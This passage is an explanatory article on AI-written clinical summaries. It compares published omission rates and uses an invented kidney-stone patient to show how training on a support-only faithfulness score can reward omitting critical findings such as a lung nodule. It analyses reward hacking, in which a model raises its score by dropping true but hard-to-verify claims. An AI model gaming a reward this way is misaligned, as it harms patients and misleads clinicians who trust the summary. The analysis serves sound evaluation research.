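# Omission of critical findings in clinical summaries trained for faithfulness

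## Clinical summaries, support scores and omissions

Clinical summarization means condensing a patient's record, or a conversation with the patient, into a shorter text that guides the patient's care. Doctors and nurses have long written these summaries themselves, but large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now draft many of them. Developers increasingly train such models on a support score, which is the share of statements in a summary that the record supports. Invented content lowers this score, but omitting an important finding does not.

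In August and September 2024, ten physicians at UC San Diego Health tried out a tool in the hospital's electronic record that used GPT-4 to summarize a patient's earlier notes. One physician found that the summary for a woman being assessed for a kidney transplant left out the transplant work-up, although one of the summarized notes listed it. Every sentence in that summary may still have been true. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) counted far more comments about missing information than about invented information. The tool ran on a model from March 2023 and could handle only 8,192 tokens (words and word fragments) at a time, so its overall results are weak evidence about current systems. The length limit does not explain the missing work-up, though, because the note was among the tool's inputs.

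### What clinical summarizers produce

The most familiar product is the visit note. An "ambient scribe" records the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts a note for the clinician to review. KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist* describes a Pennsylvania doctor showing a patient the draft note from her checkup, with sections for her medical history, the exam findings, and the assessment and treatment plan. Hospitals have adopted these tools quickly. In June 2025, 2,784 US hospitals used record software from Epic, the country's largest vendor, and 1,744 of them (63%) belonged to health systems that had installed an ambient scribe or were installing one, according to *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026).

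When a patient leaves the hospital, someone has to write a discharge summary. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* lists the usual contents, among them diagnoses, medications, allergies and test results, and notes that a single clinician who cannot have seen all of the care often writes it. The narrative part, called the brief hospital course, describes the stay and compresses a great deal. In *OmitEHR*, a Stanford study of content missing from AI-written hospital courses, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) worked with 5,000 admissions whose notes ran to 2.9 million sentences, or about 580 per stay. A family doctor or the next hospital team will often read the summary and little else. Chart summaries, such as the one in San Diego, Stanford's ChatEHR and Penn Medicine's Chart Hero, serve a clinician who is about to see the patient.

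Discharge instructions are written for patients, who are probably the readers least able to notice an omission, because few of them know what the full record contains. In *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, GPT-4o rewrote 20 cardiology discharge summaries in plain language and added lifestyle advice.

The findings section of a radiology report describes what the radiologist saw, and the impression summarizes the key observations and conclusions. A summarizer writes the impression from the findings. Where a finding appears in the report seems to affect whether later documents mention it. *Incidental pulmonary nodules reported on CT abdominal imaging* (2017) looked at small lung growths found by chance on abdominal scans, and found that a nodule was more likely to reach the discharge summary if it was mentioned in the radiology report's summary headings.

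### Checking a summary claim by claim

The source is the text being summarized, such as a consultation transcript, a set of hospital notes, or the findings section of a radiology report. To score a summary against its source, a program first breaks the summary into claims, each a single checkable statement. In *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), for example, a language model rewrites both the summary and the patient's notes as short sentences that each make one assertion. The sentences from the notes go into a searchable database. For each claim, the system retrieves the most relevant facts from the notes, up to 50 in the best-performing versions. The checker, which is another call to the same language model, compares the claim with those facts and labels it Supported, Not Supported or Not Addressed.

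One of their patients was a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. The AI-written hospital course yielded 30 claims, and the checker found support for 27. It rejected the claim that doctors had intubated him because of worsening septic shock, since the notes said he was intubated for procedures. It also rejected a history of cardiomyopathy, because the retrieved notes described extensive heart trouble but not that disease. The third unsupported claim concerned vomiting, which the retrieved notes did not mention, so the checker labeled it Not Addressed.

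The cardiomyopathy verdict could as easily have been Not Addressed, and clinicians also have trouble telling that verdict from Not Supported. When at least one of three clinicians chose Not Supported for a claim, all three agreed only about a third of the time. The distinction matters little for a support score, because the claim fails either way. On the AI-written summaries, VeriFact matched the clinicians' settled verdict for 88.8% of claims, about as often as the clinicians agreed with one another. The model also makes mistakes in the splitting step. Given a sentence that listed several tests and several normal results, it extracted the claim that a heart ultrasound had ruled out an infection around the eyes.

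Two ratios come out of this kind of checking:

precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the summary

recall = facts the summary conveys ÷ all facts on the fact list

The source supports 27 of the 30 claims in the bile-duct summary, so its precision is 0.9. The other three are hallucinations, which are claims that the source does not support. The summary's recall is unknown because measuring it requires a separate list of facts that the summary should include, and nobody drew one up. Someone has to decide what belongs on that list, whereas the claims checked for precision come from the summary itself. Chung and colleagues state that VeriFact does not address errors of omission.

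An omission is an important fact in the source that the summary does not convey. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) separates the judgment of whether a source sentence is important enough to belong in a good summary from the judgment of whether the summary covers it. Lin and colleagues point out that omissions are harder to detect than hallucinations, because a detector has to work out what matters in the chart before it can look for gaps. Coverage is the broader notion of how much source information a summary retains, important or not.

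Some omissions are harmless. A critical finding is a fact whose omission could change the patient's care, such as a drug allergy or a growth that needs another scan. Plain recall gives a critical finding the same weight as a normal temperature reading.

### Source-grounded and reference-based rewards

A reward is a score that a model is trained to increase. A source-grounded reward measures the summary against the source, and a reference-based reward compares it with a summary that a human wrote. Precision and recall mean different things in the two settings. *DocLens* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines them against a human-written note. Recall is the share of the human note's claims that the generated note conveys, and precision is the share of the generated note's claims that the human note supports. A true statement that the human left out therefore lowers precision, which is deliberate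 because the measure is meant to reward conciseness as well as accuracy.

Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, calculate precision and recall the same way, but against facts that GPT-4o extracts from the visit transcript instead of a human-written note. Their reward combines the two as F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). A source-grounded reward can therefore include recall, while a support-only score measures only precision.

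A model's discharge summary can be checked against the physician's summary or against the earlier notes, and the two can differ widely. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) extracted 33,522 facts from physician-written discharge summaries for 200 hospital stays and looked for each one in the earlier notes. They found identifiable support for only 18.8%. The rest may reflect decisions made at discharge, conversations with the patient, or the physician's own synthesis. A reward based on the physicians' summaries would therefore penalize a model for leaving out information that was not in its input. Checking against the notes alone avoids this problem but ignores what the physician chose to pass on.

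The 18.8% probably overstates the gap for a hospital that feeds its summarizer the whole record. The stays come from MIMIC-III, a public research database. Chung and colleagues point out that it has notes from intensive care but not from other wards. The test was also strict, because a single chunk of the notes had to support a fact in full.

Another weakness of human references is that they contain human omissions. In the 2017 study of abdominal scans, 208 patients had a lung nodule that needed follow-up under the guidelines of the time, but only 48 of their discharge summaries (23%) documented it. A fact list drawn from those summaries would have omitted the nodule for the other 160 patients, so a model could have achieved full recall without mentioning it.

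### How a score changes a model

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems, has the model write several outputs for the same input and gives each one a reward. The algorithm computes each output's advantage, (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation, and makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Limits on the size of each step and a penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model keep the changes gradual. Jhaveri and colleagues use a simpler form with three notes per conversation and no division by the standard deviation. If the three notes receive 6, 7 and 8 points, their advantages are −1, 0 and +1, so the model becomes more likely to write notes like the third and less likely to write notes like the first. As the textbook *Reinforcement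 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the advantage depends entirely on how an output's reward compares with the others in its group. If all three notes receive 7 points, the rewards don't change the model, even if only one of the notes mentions the patient's allergy.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of outputs, one marked better than the other. In the original method, described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), people do the marking. Training minimizes −log σ(β[log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − log(p(l)/p₀(l))]), where w is the preferred output, l the rejected one, p the probability that the model now gives to an output, and p₀ the probability that it gave before this training. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how closely the model must stay to its starting point. Training makes the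 preferred output more probable relative to the rejected one, and has the strongest effect on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. A developer can use a support score in DPO by letting a checker choose the preferred output in each pair before training. Training then treats a summary with one fewer unsupported claim than its rival the same as a summary with ten fewer, because it uses only which output was preferred.

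Either method can produce reward hacking, in which a model raises its training score without doing the intended task better.

### An invented patient

The patient described here is invented, as are her three summaries. She spends two nights in the hospital with a kidney stone, and her fact list has ten entries:

1. She came to the emergency department with pain in her right side.
2. The pain had begun six hours earlier.
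3. She had no fever.
4. Her kidney function was normal.
5. A CT scan of her abdomen showed a 4 mm stone on the right.
6. The same scan happened to show a 7 mm nodule at the base of the left lung, which needs a repeat scan in six months.
7. She received fluids and pain relief through a drip.
8. The stone passed on the second day.
9. Her pain then stopped.
10. She went home on the third day with no new medicines.

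Fact 6, the lung nodule, is the only critical finding, because a nodule can be an early cancer. The stone has passed and needs no further care. In the 2017 study, patients with a single nodule needing follow-up had an average estimated malignancy risk of 7.9%. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence as a Safety Net for Incidentally Identified Lung Nodules* reports that 117 of 389 nodules (30%) at one large center had not received appropriate follow-up, and more than half of those 117 were over 8 mm across.

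| Summary | Claims | Supported claims | Facts conveyed | Nodule included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 1, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | Yes |
| B | 4 | 4 | 1, 5, 8, 10 | No |
| C | 8 | 8 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 | No |

The one claim in Summary A that her notes don't support is that she vomited before she arrived. This error is small, and A would be far more useful to her family doctor than B, even though a score that measures only support ranks B higher. Summary C is as long as A and has no errors, but a doctor who relied on it would not know to order the second scan.

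## How often clinical summaries omit important information

AI-written clinical summaries often have gaps like the nodule missing from Summary C. Published figures for omissions range from about 3% to 86%, and much of that spread arises because researchers measure different things. Some divide omissions by the number of sentences in the source. Others report the share of summaries with at least one omission, or the share of all errors that were omissions.

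None of these figures shows that training for faithfulness caused the omissions. The researchers tested existing general-purpose models and commercial products, and nobody compared a model before and after such training. Several tests also used models from 2023, which are much less capable than current ones.

### Omitted sentences

The lowest figure comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations, and ran 18 experiments of 25 notes each to test how changes to the prompt and workflow affected errors. Two doctors reviewed all 450 transcript-note pairs sentence by sentence. They marked a note sentence as a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it, and a transcript sentence as an omission if it was clinically relevant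 but missing from the note. A senior clinician settled their disagreements.

The doctors marked 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences as omissions (3.45%) and 191 of the 12,999 note sentences as hallucinations (1.47%). The omission rate is low partly because its denominator includes every transcript sentence, and much of what people said doesn't belong in a note. The average transcript had 110 sentences, and the average note had 3.8 omissions.

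An error was major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. The notes contained 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations. Omissions were much more common overall, though only 16.7% of them were major, compared with 44% of hallucinations. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm, which is true of a single error. Just over half of the major omissions concerned the patient's current problem, and another 35% concerned the patient's history, including medications and allergies.

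The 3.45% is an average over experiments with very different results, so it does not describe any one product. With an early prompt for "ultra concise" notes, the model made 24 major omissions in 25 notes. A later version kept the request for concision but added instructions to be highly detailed, to include every important negative finding and to record in every note whether the patient had drug allergies. Major omissions fell to 10. In a separate series of experiments with structured output, similar additions to the prompt reduced major omissions from 61 to none. When the researchers had the model list the facts in the transcript before writing the note, it made 47 major omissions and 25 major hallucinations, compared with 24 and 4 under the early prompt.

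GPT-4 itself stayed the same throughout, so training did not cause these changes. Instructions about what to include can evidently change the omission rate a lot. It is less clear how well the best result would carry over to other consultations, because the researchers compared prompts on the same transcripts they used to improve them. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, which develops this kind of tool.

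Clinicians omit information too. In one of the 18 experiments, clinicians wrote the notes, which had fewer omissions than the model's notes but slightly more hallucinations. Asgari and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Moramarco and colleagues that found an average of four omissions in human-written notes. An AI summary that omits something is therefore not necessarily worse than the note it replaces.

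### Summaries with at least one omission

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) reports how many summaries omitted relevant information. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each summarized the clinicians' notes from 100 randomly selected visits to a San Francisco emergency department by adults who were not admitted to the hospital. Two emergency medicine residents compared every summary with the note across ten topics, such as allergies, test results and the plan, and recorded an omission wherever the summary lacked something in the note that they considered relevant.

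GPT-4 omitted relevant information from 47% of its summaries and GPT-3.5 from 50%. GPT-3.5's summaries were longer, with a median of 370 words compared with 235 for GPT-4, but they were no more complete. GPT-4 omitted physical examination findings most often, in 20% of its summaries. The residents noted that summaries left out a heart murmur, a cut on the patient's left side and, in one case, a possible Tylenol overdose. The prompt prohibited adding anything that was not in the note but included no guidance on what the summary had to cover.

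These notes were fairly easy to summarize. The median length was about 800 words, and Williams and colleagues excluded notes of 3,500 tokens or more because they were too long for GPT-3.5. The 42% hallucination rate, however, is probably higher than it would be in a hospital using the original notes, because the most common kind of hallucination occurred when the model filled in details that had been blacked out to protect the patient's identity.

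In the summer of 2024, 31 physicians at UC Davis Health used an ambient scribe in their clinics and rated 356 of their own draft notes. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked them whether each draft left out anything they would have included when writing without AI. The physicians reported an omission in 64 notes (18%) and a hallucination in 41 (11.5%).

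This figure is one of the few from ordinary practice, and the physician who judged each note had been at the visit. It is probably an undercount, because the physicians typically rated a draft about four hours after the visit and could not report a missing detail that they had forgotten by then. They were also volunteers, and most rated fewer than the 20 notes the project team had requested.

The trial of a chart-review tool in San Diego is consistent with these findings, but it did not measure how often summaries omit information. Its ten physicians wrote comments on 147 summaries, which two reviewers sorted by theme. Kahl and colleagues counted 46 comments about missing information, 5 about hallucinated or mistaken information, and 27 about technical limits such as the cap on input length. Nobody checked every summary against the notes, so a summary that drew no complaints could still have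 omitted something. One summary left out a patient's severe premenstrual symptoms even though her doctors had changed her medication because of them.

Some of the complaints may reflect the physician's specialty more than the quality of the summary. The tool used the same prompt for everyone, but emergency physicians and primary care doctors look for different things in a chart. The positive or negative rating also hid some problems, because physicians sometimes rated a summary positive and then criticized it in their comments.

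### Omissions as a share of errors

Several audits of AI scribes report omissions as a percentage of all the errors they find. This percentage does not measure how often omissions happen. A scribe that rarely makes errors will still have a high percentage if most of them are omissions.

*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) tested two commercial products on scripts from 11 real outpatient visits. A researcher read the patient's lines and a medical resident read the doctor's while the scribe listened, and the resident then checked the draft note for errors. The residents found 127 errors in 44 drafts. Omissions of key information made up 83% of the errors for one product (2.5 per draft) and 54% for the other (1.5 per draft). The second product's percentage was lower partly because its notes contained more irrelevant or misplaced text, which also counted as errors.

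Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024), in *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, had ChatGPT-4, rather than a commercial scribe, write notes from the transcripts of 14 simulated visits. They gave it a one-line prompt and ran each transcript three times. Two raters scored the notes against clinical experts' lists of what each should contain. The notes averaged 23.6 errors per case, of which 86.3% were omissions.

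That is about 20 omissions per case, eight times as many as for the first of Biro's products, although omissions made up nearly the same share of errors in both. The scoring probably explains part of the difference, because a rater working down a list will notice small gaps that a resident reading a finished note would pass over. Not all of the gaps were small. One note lacked a recommendation to admit a patient with pneumonia to the hospital, and another left out the results of a heart ultrasound.

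The three versions of a note often omitted different facts. On average, ChatGPT-4 reported 53% of the listed facts correctly in all three versions and nearly 30% in only one or two. Many of the facts missing from one version therefore appeared in another. This variation makes omissions harder to guard against, because a clinician cannot learn which parts of a note to distrust.

Anderson and colleagues (2025) played 14 simulated visits to five scribe platforms. Omissions accounted for 76.3% of the errors, according to *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026).

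### The 2026 census of three scribes

Fox and colleagues' own audit is the best evidence here on current products. They put the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026, and collected 565 notes. Some consultations were UK primary care visits with real clinicians and actors as patients, some came from a collection of US outpatient visits, and the researchers wrote the rest.

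A language model searched each note twelve times. Eleven searches each looked for one known type of error, and the twelfth looked for anything else. The searches produced 13,678 possible errors, and the model discarded more than half of these as unimportant. Two models from different developers then compared the remaining 5,898 with the transcript, with instructions to reject every error they defensibly could. A third model decided the cases where they disagreed. This left 618 errors, but many were the same mistake found by more than one search, and the researchers estimate that there were about 265 distinct errors.

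This method found at least one error in 31.3% of the notes and at least one omission in 15.4%. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors, far below the 54% to 86.3% in the earlier audits. Fox and colleagues attribute the difference to their method rather than to better scribes. The reviewing models confirmed 24.6% of the possible fabrications as errors but only 6.1% of the possible omissions, which require judging whether the missing fact belonged in the note.

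As a test of how much the strict instructions mattered, one of the models reviewed 1,295 of the possible errors again under a lenient instruction to keep anything that a reasonable reader would want corrected before the note entered the record. The model accepted 79.0% of the possible errors, compared with 9.3% under the strict instruction. The proportion of notes with at least one accepted error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

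This shows that an error rate is hard to interpret without knowing the standard used to judge errors. But strictness alone does not explain the low share of omissions. Under every standard that Fox and colleagues tried, omissions made up between 22% and 34% of the accepted errors, well below the share in the earlier audits. The first stage of the search may have found proportionally fewer omissions than a human reader would, or the scribes of 2026 may omit less than those of 2024. The census cannot separate these explanations.

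The 15.4% figure may be too low. A physician on the research team and an independent clinician each reviewed a sample of errors without knowing which ones the models had accepted. They upheld nearly all of the accepted errors, but they also judged all 13 rejected ones in their samples to be genuine. Those 13 came from a group that the models had rated as important before rejecting them. But the clinicians judged almost every suggested error to be genuine, so they may have been too willing to accept them.

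The omissions that remained were mostly of information a later reader would want. The largest group of errors involved allergies and medications. In one of these, the clinician asked about allergies and got an answer, but the note recorded a prescription without any allergy status. Another group came entirely from one product, which left out the working diagnosis in 22 consultations. In one, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note gave the resulting advice without the diagnosis. Both note templates the researchers used with this product had the same fault, so the product's note format may be the cause.

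### Why the figures differ so much

| Study | What was summarized, and by what | What the figure counts | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Mock consultations, GPT-4 | Share of transcript sentences | 3.45% |
| Fox and colleagues | Recorded and scripted consultations, three scribes | Share of notes with at least one | 15.4% |
| Taylor and colleagues | Clinic visits, one scribe | Share of notes with at least one | 18% |
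| Williams and colleagues | Emergency notes, GPT-4 | Share of summaries with at least one | 47% |
| Biro | Scripted visits, two scribes | Share of all errors | 54% and 83% |
| Anderson and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues | Simulated visits, five scribes | Share of all errors | 76.3% |
| Kernberg and colleagues | Simulated visits, ChatGPT-4 | Share of all errors | 86.3% |

The unit of counting explains much of the distance between 3% and 47%. If a share p of source sentences are omissions, and these fall at random, then the share of summaries with at least one omission is

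1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where n is the number of sentences in the source. For the notes that Asgari and colleagues studied, p is 0.0345 and n is about 110, which gives 98%. If only major omissions count, p falls to 0.0058 and the result is 47%, the same as the figure for emergency summaries. The match is a coincidence, and the true share was probably lower because the major omissions were concentrated in the experiments with weaker prompts. Even so, one set of notes can give an omission rate below 1% or close to half, depending on how someone reports it.

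The formula also shows why longer sources have higher omission rates when researchers count per document, since each extra sentence is another chance for an omission. Length seems to raise the rate per sentence as well. Kernberg and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4 reported a smaller share of facts correctly when the transcript was longer or had more facts to report. Bedi and colleagues, who count per source sentence, measured omission rates from 9.3% for radiology findings averaging eight sentences to 61.0% for hospital records averaging about 360. Discharge summaries are usually written from hospital records, so the low rates for short consultations are a poor guide to how complete a discharge summary will be.

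Researchers also differ on who decides what is important. At UC Davis, physicians counted an omission when a summary lacked something they would have written, so those who write detailed notes would report more omissions than those who write brief ones. Experts drew up a list in advance for checking ChatGPT-4's notes, while the emergency residents decided case by case. The residents initially agreed on 91.9% of their judgments about omissions, slightly less than for hallucinations or inaccuracies. Language models also have trouble judging importance. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), two models that graded the importance of the same details without a rubric agreed only slightly more often than chance.

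Some annotation schemes count a fact as omitted if it is missing from the section where it belongs, even if it appears elsewhere in the note, because a clinician who checks the medication list for an allergy may not see it in a paragraph about the patient's childhood. The census accepted a mention anywhere in the note. Fox and colleagues examined 40 possible omissions that the reviewing models had rejected, and found that 10 were rejected because the fact was mentioned elsewhere.

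Only the census and the UC Davis trial report the same unit for the same kind of document. Their results, 15.4% and 18%, are close, which is mildly reassuring, but their methods otherwise have so little in common that the agreement could easily be a coincidence. For commercial scribes in outpatient visits, a reasonable working estimate is that about one note in six has an omission that matters to the physician. That figure would be considerably higher under a looser definition of error.

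### How serious the omissions were

Most of the omissions that clinicians graded had little potential for harm. Asgari and colleagues classed 83.3% of the omissions they found as minor. For the emergency summaries, one senior physician scored the potential harm of each GPT-4 error from 0 (none) to 7 (death). Omissions averaged 0.67, below the score for mild distress or inconvenience. Hallucinations averaged 0.42, so omissions were slightly more harmful on average, but the most dangerous error was a hallucination that attributed a patient's vertigo to a likely stroke when the actual diagnosis was a migraine.

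Two omissions scored 4, meaning potential permanent harm. One summary did not mention that staff had activated the hospital's emergency response for a stroke, and the other left out a measurement of pressure inside the eye. Such cases matter most for safety, but an average of 0.67 does not show them.

The physicians at UC Davis rated severity from 0 to 5. Of the 64 notes with an omission, 45 received a 1 or a 2, and 7 received a 4 or a 5, the scores for serious or imminent risk if nobody corrected the draft. One draft rated 5 left out a CT scan the clinician had discussed. Those 7 notes are 2% of the sample. The physicians in the pilot generated 7,545 notes in two months, so if the sample was typical, about 150 drafts had an omission this serious.

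Such an omission reaches the patient's record unless the physician adds the missing information when editing the note. Among the 960 notes for which Taylor and colleagues had editing data, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words per note, and 14.9% of the notes entered the record unchanged. Many of the unchanged notes may not have needed edits.

Two other results look more alarming. The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, reports that the scribes in Anderson's study averaged three errors per case that could have caused moderate or severe harm. That average includes all types of error, not only omissions. In the census, 476 of the 617 errors with a severity grade were critical, meaning they could plausibly change a clinical decision or affect safety. This proportion is weak evidence about scribe errors in general, because the models had already filtered out most of the less important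 ones.

These grades all describe what could happen, and none of the studies followed patients to find out whether an omission led to a missed treatment or a late diagnosis. The outcome depends a good deal on whether the clinician who signs the note notices the omission, and Biro suggests that omissions may be the hardest errors to catch. To notice one, the clinician has to remember what the patient said, perhaps after seeing several other patients, whereas an invented statement is visible in the note.

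## Why a support-only score favors saying less

Clinical summaries omit a lot even without training for faithfulness, and training on a support-only score could make this worse. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the reason, though for general question answering. An answer that states one correct fact and a detailed answer with 50 facts and no errors both have perfect precision, but the first is much easier to write.

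### The inclusion rule

Suppose that a summary has N claims and the checker marks S of them supported, so its score is S/N. The model could add one more claim, which the checker will mark supported with probability p. The expected score then changes by

(S + p)/(N + 1) − S/N = (p − S/N)/(N + 1)

This is positive only if p is greater than S/N. Similarly, a new mark raises a student's average only if it is above the current average. If a summary already scores 100%, adding a claim that is certain to pass leaves the score unchanged, and adding a less certain one lowers the expected score.

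Deleting a claim that is less likely than average to pass raises the expected score. The remaining claims then have a higher average, so another may fall below it and become worth deleting. Repeating this eventually leaves only the claim or claims most likely to pass.

Of the three summaries of the invented kidney stone patient, A scores 7/8, or 0.875, while B and C both score 1. Deleting A's false claim about vomiting would raise its score to 7/7, or 1, which is the improvement the score is meant to encourage. Deleting the lung nodule as well would leave the score at 1, with 6/6 claims supported. If the original Summary A mentioned her lack of fever instead of the nodule, it would still score 0.875, because the nodule counts the same as any other supported claim. Adding the nodule to Summary B would lower its expected score from 1 to 4.95/5, or 0.99, if the checker has a 95% chance of marking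 the nodule supported.

Suppose GRPO samples A, B and C as one group. Their mean score is 0.958, and their advantages are about −1.4 for A and +0.7 each for B and C. Training therefore makes A, the only summary that mentions the nodule, less likely. A's error is small, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so A would have the same advantage if it had scored 0.5.

The score favors shorter summaries only because the model can misread the record and the checker can make mistakes. Without those errors, every true claim would have a p of 1, and a long summary would score the same as a short one. The score would still not reward the model for mentioning the nodule.

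### Precision falls as answers get longer

The rule favors short text only if the claims a model could add are more likely to be unsupported than the ones it has already made. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that this is the case, at least when a model writes from memory. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and varied only the requested length. Their program checked each fact against Wikipedia, then searched Google for the ones Wikipedia didn't support. Precision was about 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

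The added text was less accurate than these averages suggest. If the biographies had the same number of facts per word at every length, the extra 400 words had a precision of about 89.5%. That is below the short version's 94.5%, so under the inclusion rule a model would do better to stop at 100 words, even though this would leave the reader worse off, because the 500-word biography has nearly five times as many correct facts.

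Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the decline. One was that early errors lead to later ones. They falsified the opening sentence of each biography, for example by changing the date of birth, and had the model continue. Precision in the later sentences was 91.2%, almost the same as the 90.8% after the original opening. Another explanation was that models become less accurate as the preceding text gets longer, but a 200-word section on a person's career was about as accurate after 400 words of other material as after 100.

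Precision did depend on how much the model had to write about one topic. It was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points lower when the model wrote 400 words on a single topic, such as the person's early life, than when the 400 words covered two topics. The researchers call this "facts exhaustion", meaning that the model uses up the facts it can recall reliably and then turns to details it recalls less reliably.

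A clinical summarizer is unlikely to run out of facts in this way, because the patient's record may contain hundreds of sentences. The decline could well be smaller for clinical summaries, and for models newer than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o that Zhao and colleagues used. But some claims about a patient are still safer than others, and a short summary can include only the safest ones.

### Facts that are hard to confirm

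The probability p is the chance that the checker marks a claim supported, which is not the same as the chance that the claim is true. Let t be the probability that a claim is true, a the probability that the checker accepts it if it is true, and b the probability that the checker accepts it if it is false. Then

p = ta + (1 − t)b

For a fact that the model has certainly read correctly, t is 1 and p equals a. If the checker accepts only 80% of true claims of that kind, including one lowers the expected score of any summary that scores above 0.8. The model therefore first drops the facts that the checker is least likely to confirm, even if they are correct and the patient's care depends on them.

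Facts whose evidence is scattered across the source probably belong to this group. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) tested six checkers on summaries of science fiction stories and legal judgments, and on answers drawn from several computer science papers. The setup compared each summary sentence with one retrieved passage at a time and kept the highest score, so it could not combine evidence from two passages. For the stories and judgments, most checkers gave lower scores to broad sentences whose meaning overlapped with much of the source.

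The scores also depended heavily on how much source text the checker received. One checker, AlignScore, gave the legal summaries an average score of 0.36 with only the retrieved sentence and 0.64 with two neighboring sentences added on each side. Some checkers produced lower scores after GPT-4o rewrote a summary more concisely, although the rewriting was supposed to preserve the meaning. None of the documents were medical, and Mujahid and colleagues did not compare the scores with human judgments, so some of the low scores may have been accurate.

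The computer science papers showed the opposite pattern, and broad claims tended to score higher. Mujahid and colleagues suggest that several papers may have stated the same thing, which would make support easier to find. A hospital record may be more like these papers than like a novel, because its notes repeat the main complaint. In the kidney stone patient's record, nearly every note would mention the stone, while the nodule might appear only in the radiology report. A checker that has to search for evidence would then confirm the stone more reliably than the nodule.

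Clinical checkers depend on retrieval too. When Chung and colleagues varied the settings of VeriFact, the number of facts it retrieved for each claim mattered most. Its agreement with clinicians was still improving at 50 facts, the most the hardware allowed. Its verdicts were also better when it searched the whole record instead of only the current admission. A checker used for training has to score every summary the model samples, so a developer may be tempted to retrieve fewer facts to save time. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut their checker's time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds so that they could use it as a reward.

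The way a program splits sentences into claims can also make a model more likely to omit an important finding. Chung and colleagues got about 2.2 times as many claims by splitting text into single assertions as by splitting it into sentences. The sentence about the nodule could become three claims: that the scan showed a nodule, that it was 7 mm across, and that the patient needs another scan in six months. If the radiologist recorded the nodule but left the follow-up to the treating doctor, the third claim, which her family doctor most needs, would be the hardest to confirm. A model could raise its expected score by mentioning the nodule and leaving out the repeat scan.

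### Valid inferences marked as hallucinations

A checker that accepts only what the source states outright is most likely to reject claims that require medical inference. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) tested such a checker on AI-written notes for 100 visits in specialties from cardiology to family medicine. The checker was instructed to mark a claim as hallucinated if nobody had directly stated it in the conversation. On average, it rejected 35.2% of the claims in a note, while human annotators rejected 10.4%.

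One patient had burning stomach pain and had taken ibuprofen almost every day for six months. The strict checker rejected the claim that he was on lisinopril because he had called the drug by its brand name, Zestril. It rejected "nausea without emesis" because he had said "vomiting". It also rejected the diagnosis of peptic ulcer disease. The doctor never named the disease but did stop the ibuprofen, prescribe a drug to protect the stomach lining and order a test for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that causes ulcers.

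The patient had once developed a rash from penicillin, and his doctor planned to treat any *H. pylori* infection without it. The strict checker also rejected the link between this plan and the allergy, because the doctor had not explained the choice of antibiotic and the allergy was in a different section of the note. It accepted the plain statement that he was allergic to penicillin. A model trained against this checker would score best by recording the allergy and leaving out what it meant for his treatment.

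Vachhani and colleagues then wrote new instructions for the checker. The revised version accepted synonyms and reasonable medical inferences, looked for evidence in every section, and could consult reference material on drug names and diagnoses. It rejected 9.1% of the claims, close to the annotators' rate. Vachhani and colleagues warn that penalizing valid inferences could lead to notes that are faithful to the transcript but clinically incomplete. They did not test this prediction by training a model on either checker, but it follows from the inclusion rule for claims with a p near zero.

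A lenient checker can accept unsupported claims. The revised one accepted a plan to consider referring the patient to a gastroenterologist if his symptoms persisted. The doctor had never mentioned a referral, but guidelines recommend one. The next doctor to read the note could reasonably assume the first doctor had planned it. The similar averages also don't show that the checker and the annotators rejected the same claims.

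A better checker does not remove the incentive to leave things out. As the checker accepts more claims, S/N rises, so a new claim needs a higher chance of passing to avoid lowering the score. If the checker accepts 91% of claims, adding an inference with an 85% chance of passing would still lower the expected score.

### Other ways to score support

Short summaries score very differently depending on how a developer combines the same verdicts. The one-line summary in the table contains a single supported claim, that the patient had a kidney stone.

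| Score | Empty summary | One line | A | B | C | Adding a claim helps if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share supported, S/N | Undefined | 1 | 0.875 | 1 | 1 | p > S/N |
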